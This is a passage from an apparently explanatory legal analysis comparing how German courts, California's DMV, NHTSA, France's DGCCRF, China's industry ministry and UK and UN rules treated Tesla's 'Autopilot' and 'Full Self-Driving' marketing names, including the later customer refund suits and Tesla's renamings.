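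However, the survey did not test the German order page. Its participants were Americans who heard a name without the surrounding text that the Higher Regional Court relied on. Some would also have known that "Autopilot" was Tesla's and answered based on what they had heard about the cars.

A survey published in October 2018 by the European crash-test organisation Euro NCAP and Thatcham Research gives the appeal court less support. It covered more than 1,500 car owners in seven countries, including Germany, and seven in ten believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. The question was general, and people may have meant quite different things by a self-driving car. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that car buyers broadly knew no such car was available, unless those who reached Tesla's order page were much better informed than other car owners.

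Familiarity with the car does not seem to remove the problem either. In October 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Forty-two percent of the Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

The 2022 results also suggest that a system's behaviour shapes its users' beliefs at least as much as its name does. The share was even higher, at 53%, among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, although that name sounds less capable. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. Among users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which has "pilot" in its name but requires hands on the wheel, the share was 12%.

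The surveys suggest that the Regional Court was right to worry about the name but exaggerated what it led people to believe. They cannot show which court read the 2019 page correctly, because none of them tested the whole page on a sample of German car buyers.

### What followed in Germany

Tesla became more careful about giving dates but kept making bold claims about future autonomy. A screenshot from 13 February 2022, four months after the appeal judgment, shows Tesla advertising "voll autonomes Fahren für die meisten Szenarien" ("fully autonomous driving for most scenarios"). Tesla also advertised hardware that would make Autopilot possible today and "vollkommen autonomes Fahren in der Zukunft" ("completely autonomous driving in the future"). These claims are at least as bold as "Volles Potenzial", but they give no deadline, so the surviving part of the ban would hardly have applied to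 them.

The screenshot is known because a disappointed customer presented it in court. Buyers had begun to sue over Autopilot themselves, using sales law instead of competition law, to get their money back rather than to stop an advertisement.

Some Tesla buyers won refunds in court. In July 2022, two weeks before the Federal Court of Justice ended the advertising case, Der Spiegel reported that a Munich court had ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 a customer had paid for a Model X. An expert had found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles, such as a narrowing road at a construction site, and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla's lawyers objected that Autopilot was not designed for city traffic. The judges replied that drivers could not be expected to keep switching it on and off, because this would distract them. This was Tesla's second such defeat in Germany, according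 to *German court orders Tesla to refund Model X owner over Autopilot issues* (McDee, 2022). A few months earlier, another court had ordered the company to buy back a Model 3.

A later buyer was less successful, and the Bamberg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 22 December 2025, in OLG Bamberg's *Zum Widerruf eines im Fernabsatz abgeschlossenen Kaufvertrags über ein Elektro-Fahrzeug* (2025). He had ordered a Model 3 for €65,020 in March 2022 with "Enhanced Autopilot", a package below Full Self-Driving. He complained that the car braked for no reason on Autopilot, misjudged distances when parking and ran its wipers at the wrong times. On appeal he added that Tesla had deceived him about the on-board computer, known as Hardware 3. He cited Musk's January 2025 statement that owners who had bought Full Self-Driving would need a replacement computer.

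The court rejected the claim of deception for two reasons. Under German law, a buyer can get out of a contract for fraud only if the seller misrepresented something that can be checked objectively. The judges treated Tesla's February 2022 statements as promotional praise with no verifiable content, not as a promise that the installed hardware would suffice without an upgrade (para 57). The man also had not bought Full Self-Driving, so autonomy was evidently not decisive in his purchase (para 61).

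The second reason is convincing, but the first is doubtful. Whether a computer is powerful enough to run a particular kind of software is a question of fact, even if nobody can check it yet. The Regional Court had understood the milder phrase "Volles Potenzial" as a statement about what the car's equipment could do. The two rulings do not formally conflict, because competition law requires only a danger that buyers will be misled, while fraud also requires intent and a buyer who acted on the false statement. But a buyer who had paid for the full package would have a better case than this buyer.

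The alleged faults did not help his claim either. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Autopilot, the parking aid and the wipers were defective, without hearing evidence on it. They classed all three as digital products, to which separate rules have applied since January 2022. Under these rules, a buyer can return the whole car only if the faulty software makes it unfit for ordinary use. This car had covered 73,975 kilometres and drove normally by hand. He could have claimed at most the part of the price that corresponded to the faulty functions, in exchange for giving up the software, but he had not asked for that (paras 67–77).

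The Model X customer almost certainly bought her car before those rules took effect, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. Under the Bamberg approach, anyone who has bought a Tesla since then can recover part of the price if Autopilot is defective, but can seldom return the car.

At the 2020 trial, Tesla had cited the twelve ultrasonic sensors on its cars as evidence that they could in principle drive themselves. The Bamberg buyer's car had no such sensors. Tesla had told him in its app in November 2022 that it was switching to cameras alone, and he had tapped "Akzeptieren und weiter mit Auslieferung" ("accept and continue with delivery"). The court in his case held that by doing so he had agreed to the change (paras 78–79).

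## How have authorities in other countries judged the same names?

Authorities elsewhere have mostly judged the names more harshly than the Munich appeal court did. California went furthest. Its Department of Motor Vehicles found in December 2025 that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there within about two months. In October 2026 Tesla also gave up the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe, after the German government objected to it.

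### The complaints in California

The DMV licenses the companies that build and sell cars in California and can suspend their licences for misleading advertising. In May 2021 it confirmed to the Associated Press that it was reviewing how Tesla advertised FSD (Fortune, 2021). Tesla was then selling the package for $10,000 on its website, where it also told buyers that the cars could not drive themselves.

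On 28 July 2022, the day the Federal Court of Justice ended the German case, the DMV served Tesla with two complaints, one against its manufacturer's licence and one against its dealer's licence. In the dealer complaint, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the department objected to four items that it had found in Tesla's marketing, mainly on the website, on at least five dates since May 2021:

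- the name "Autopilot"
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability"
- a statement that the system was designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat"
- a description of a journey in which the owner gets in, names a destination, gets out at the entrance and leaves the car to park itself, until "a tap on your phone summons it back to you"

Tesla had advertised Summon on the German order page too, but that page contained nothing as explicit as the third item.

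The DMV relied on a section of the state's Vehicle Code that forbids untrue or misleading advertising, and on a regulation against advertising claims with no basis in fact. It asked for the licence to be suspended or revoked, and for compensation for anyone who had lost money. In later press releases, the department dates the accusations to November 2023. It presumably filed an amended version then, since Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* gives the title of the manufacturer case as "First Amended Accusation".

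In June 2024 Tesla's lawyers asked a judge to throw out the California DMV's case, arguing that Tesla told drivers many times that they had to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars could do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla had made the same argument in Munich about the German word "Potenzial". Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

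### What the judge found

An administrative law judge in California hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, then proposes a decision that the agency may adopt or change. Cox, the judge in Tesla's case, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued her proposed decision on 20 November. She found against Tesla on both names, for different reasons.

Cox called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", in a passage quoted by Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean that the car fully drove itself. It had also said that the sentence about trips with "no action required" described its plans for the future. Cox rejected that reading because the sentence was in the present tense.

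Cox did not consider the word "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but she placed it in a "long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability. She found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

As far as press reports show, the Munich Higher Regional Court did not consider this mistake. Cox also looked at surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, whereas the Munich Regional Court had only a survey of Tesla drivers.

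Tesla responded, much as it had to the German authorities in 2016, that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Cox had already addressed this argument, writing that the DMV's authority over advertising "does not depend on evidence that any particular advertising actually has deceived" anyone, as quoted in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*.

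### The order, and Tesla's two answers to it

Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to expect the company to change the Autopilot name without the threat of suspension. She declined to order compensation because the case had not established any measurable financial loss.

The California DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently, which spared Tesla's factory in Fremont. The dealer suspension could still take effect. Some reports gave Tesla 60 days to avoid it and others 90. According to The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now*, the suspension was on hold for 90 days, during which Tesla had 60 days to file a statement and the DMV then had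 15 days to answer.

Tesla could satisfy the DMV's order by stating either that it no longer used "Autopilot" for systems below Level 3 or that it had changed Autopilot to work at Level 3 or above. The DMV made use of the name depend on the system's level of automation, which neither Munich court had done.

The California DMV did not require any further change to "Full Self-Driving". Its director, Steve Gordon, said the department had narrowed its focus to "Autopilot" because Tesla had altered the other name during the proceedings, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla was by then selling the package as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

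Oddly, Tesla had to give up "Autopilot", which Cox found merely ambiguous, but could keep "Full Self-Driving", which she found false, by adding "Supervised" in brackets. The added word is better than a footnote in that anyone who reads the name also reads the correction. But "full self-driving" and "supervised" contradict each other, and in 2022 the DMV had written that a disclaimer contradicting a misleading label "does not cure the violation".

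Tesla complied with the California DMV but also sued it. It dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing and renamed the feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla had long used that term for the part of Autopilot that controls speed but does not steer, so more than the name may have changed. On 17 February 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done enough to keep its licences.

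Four days earlier, Tesla had asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set aside the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). The DMV told CNBC that Tesla "agreed to stop this practice, and now they’re challenging it anyway" (*Tesla sues Calif. DMV after agency called its autopilot deceptive marketing*, 2026). Tesla had until 14 February to seek a court review, so it had to file before it knew whether the DMV would accept its changes, which makes the challenge look less contradictory. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* gives the case number as 26STCP00629. No ruling had become public by early December 2026.

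Although Tesla had avoided the penalty, it also had a practical reason to fight the DMV's finding. Customers in California are suing the company over its self-driving claims, and Electrek expected the finding to help them.

On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of those customers sue together over Tesla's statement that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The judges held that the customers could not show that all of them had been exposed to the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The DMV did not have to show that any particular buyer had seen or believed Tesla's claims. Neither did the Wettbewerbszentrale in Munich, although the German buyers who later sued for refunds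 did.

### Why California and Munich disagreed

The basic legal tests are similar. Both depend on how a reasonable member of the public would understand an advertisement, and neither requires proof of an actual victim. Cox might well have reached the same result if she had applied section 5 UWG to the same evidence.

She had different evidence, though. The Munich courts read one order page from 2019, while the DMV based its case on several versions of Tesla's website, including the sentence promising trips with no action by the driver. That sentence makes readers more likely to take "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" literally, so part of the difference probably comes from what Tesla wrote in each country.

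The California DMV could also judge the names against a legal definition. Under state law, a car is not autonomous if a human must actively monitor it, and a state regulation forbids advertising a car as autonomous when it does not meet the legal definition. German competition law contains no such definition for advertisements, so the Munich judges relied more on their own sense of what car buyers know.

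The authorities disagree most about disclaimers. The Higher Regional Court accepted Tesla's argument that the context on its website explained the name. Tesla's lawyer made a similar argument at the California hearing, saying the company had "clearly and consistently" explained the need for supervision, but the argument failed. The DMV maintained that a company cannot make a false claim prominently and then withdraw it in small print, because the contradiction is itself misleading. That standard is stricter than even the Munich Regional Court's, which would have allowed the name with a clear notice.

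The DMV's view is persuasive for "Full Self-Driving", where the explanation has to contradict the plain meaning of the words. It is weaker for "Autopilot", which Cox found ambiguous, because an explanation can clarify the intended meaning without contradicting the name. Whether the explanation prevents misunderstanding in practice depends on how many buyers read it and remember it while driving.

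The sanctions help explain why Tesla responded differently in Germany and California. The Munich Regional Court threatened Tesla with fines over the wording of one page. California's DMV threatened to stop Tesla's sales for a month in the state, its largest American market, unless it removed the name from all its marketing. Tesla kept advertising with "Autopilot" in Germany while it appealed, but in California it gave up the name before any court had reviewed the order.

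### The federal safety agencies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that orders recalls in the United States, criticised the name "Autopilot" on safety grounds. It investigated the system from 2021 to April 2024 and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

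In the document closing the investigation, NHTSA wrote that the term "Autopilot" suggests that drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the system too much. It noted that other carmakers generally use more cautious words, such as "assist".

NHTSA did not make Tesla change the name. The agency's powers concern defects in vehicles, and Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks on the driver's attention through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate. Its remarks are still useful evidence, because the agency had examined hundreds of crashes and was not deciding an advertising dispute. They do not show how many of the drivers in those crashes had been misled by the name, since some may have known the rules and ignored them.

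The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the name "Full Self-Driving" "misleading and irresponsible" in 2021, but Tesla kept it.

### France and China

The French order is the closest foreign parallel to the Munich case, because French law on misleading commercial practices implements the same EU directive as section 5 UWG. In June 2025 France's consumer-protection and anti-fraud authority, the DGCCRF, announced that it had ordered Tesla's French company to stop misleading customers about its cars' ability to drive fully autonomously. Tesla had four months to comply, after which it faced a penalty of €50,000 for each day of delay.

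The DGCCRF had acted after consumers complained through a government website, and its order also covered matters such as refunds and delivery. France thus has the kind of public enforcer that Germany lacks. The order dealt with claims that the cars could drive fully autonomously, so it does not contradict the Munich appeal court on the name "Autopilot".

When California's DMV announced its decision, it said it was asking Tesla "to do their job, as they've done in other markets", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025). In China, one such market, Tesla removed "Full Self-Driving" from the name of its package in March 2025 and called the package "Intelligent Assisted Driving".

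Three weeks later, China's industry ministry told carmakers at a meeting not to exaggerate what their assistance systems could do. Reuters reported that the ministry had banned terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements for these systems. A crash in late March had killed three people in a Xiaomi car that had been using its assistance system shortly before impact. Tesla's renaming came before both the crash and the meeting, so neither can have caused it, though Tesla may have expected stricter rules. The ministry's instruction applied to the whole industry and was not a finding about Tesla.

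### Rules written in advance

Every authority that judged Tesla's advertising had to work out how people would understand words already in use. Legislators can avoid some of that work by deciding in advance which words carmakers may use.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A company that uses them to market any other vehicle to drivers commits an offence. It is also an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself without their monitoring it, whatever words the company uses. Parliament presumably added this broader offence because a list of reserved terms, though easy to enforce, is also easy to get round with a new name. When the government consulted on the list in 2025, it was aiming to have the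 whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets technical requirements for assistance systems that both steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It also forbids manufacturers from describing such a system in a way that would mislead customers about what it can do. The wording leaves as much room for argument as section 5 UWG, but the European countries that have adopted the regulation apply it when they decide whether to approve a system, before a carmaker can sell it.

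When Tesla needs approval for a system, governments have leverage over its name that the German transport authorities lacked when they objected to "Autopilot" in 2016. Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (FSD) "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). *Aus FSD wird Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla wanted EU-wide approval for the system and that the new name met a demand of the German federal government. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) also explains the change as an attempt to secure approval. The new name applies in Britain too, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. In the United States, Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

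| Authority | Finding or position | Effect on Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, 2025 | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" are misleading | Dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing; had already added "(Supervised)" to FSD; is challenging the order in court |
| NHTSA, 2024 | "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much | No order to change the name |
| DGCCRF (France), 2025 | Claims of fully autonomous driving are misleading | Four months to stop, then €50,000 a day |
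| Industry ministry (China), 2025 | Carmakers must not exaggerate what assistance systems can do | Had already removed "Full Self-Driving" from the Chinese name |
| German federal government, 2026 | "Full Self-Driving" is misleading | Renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe |
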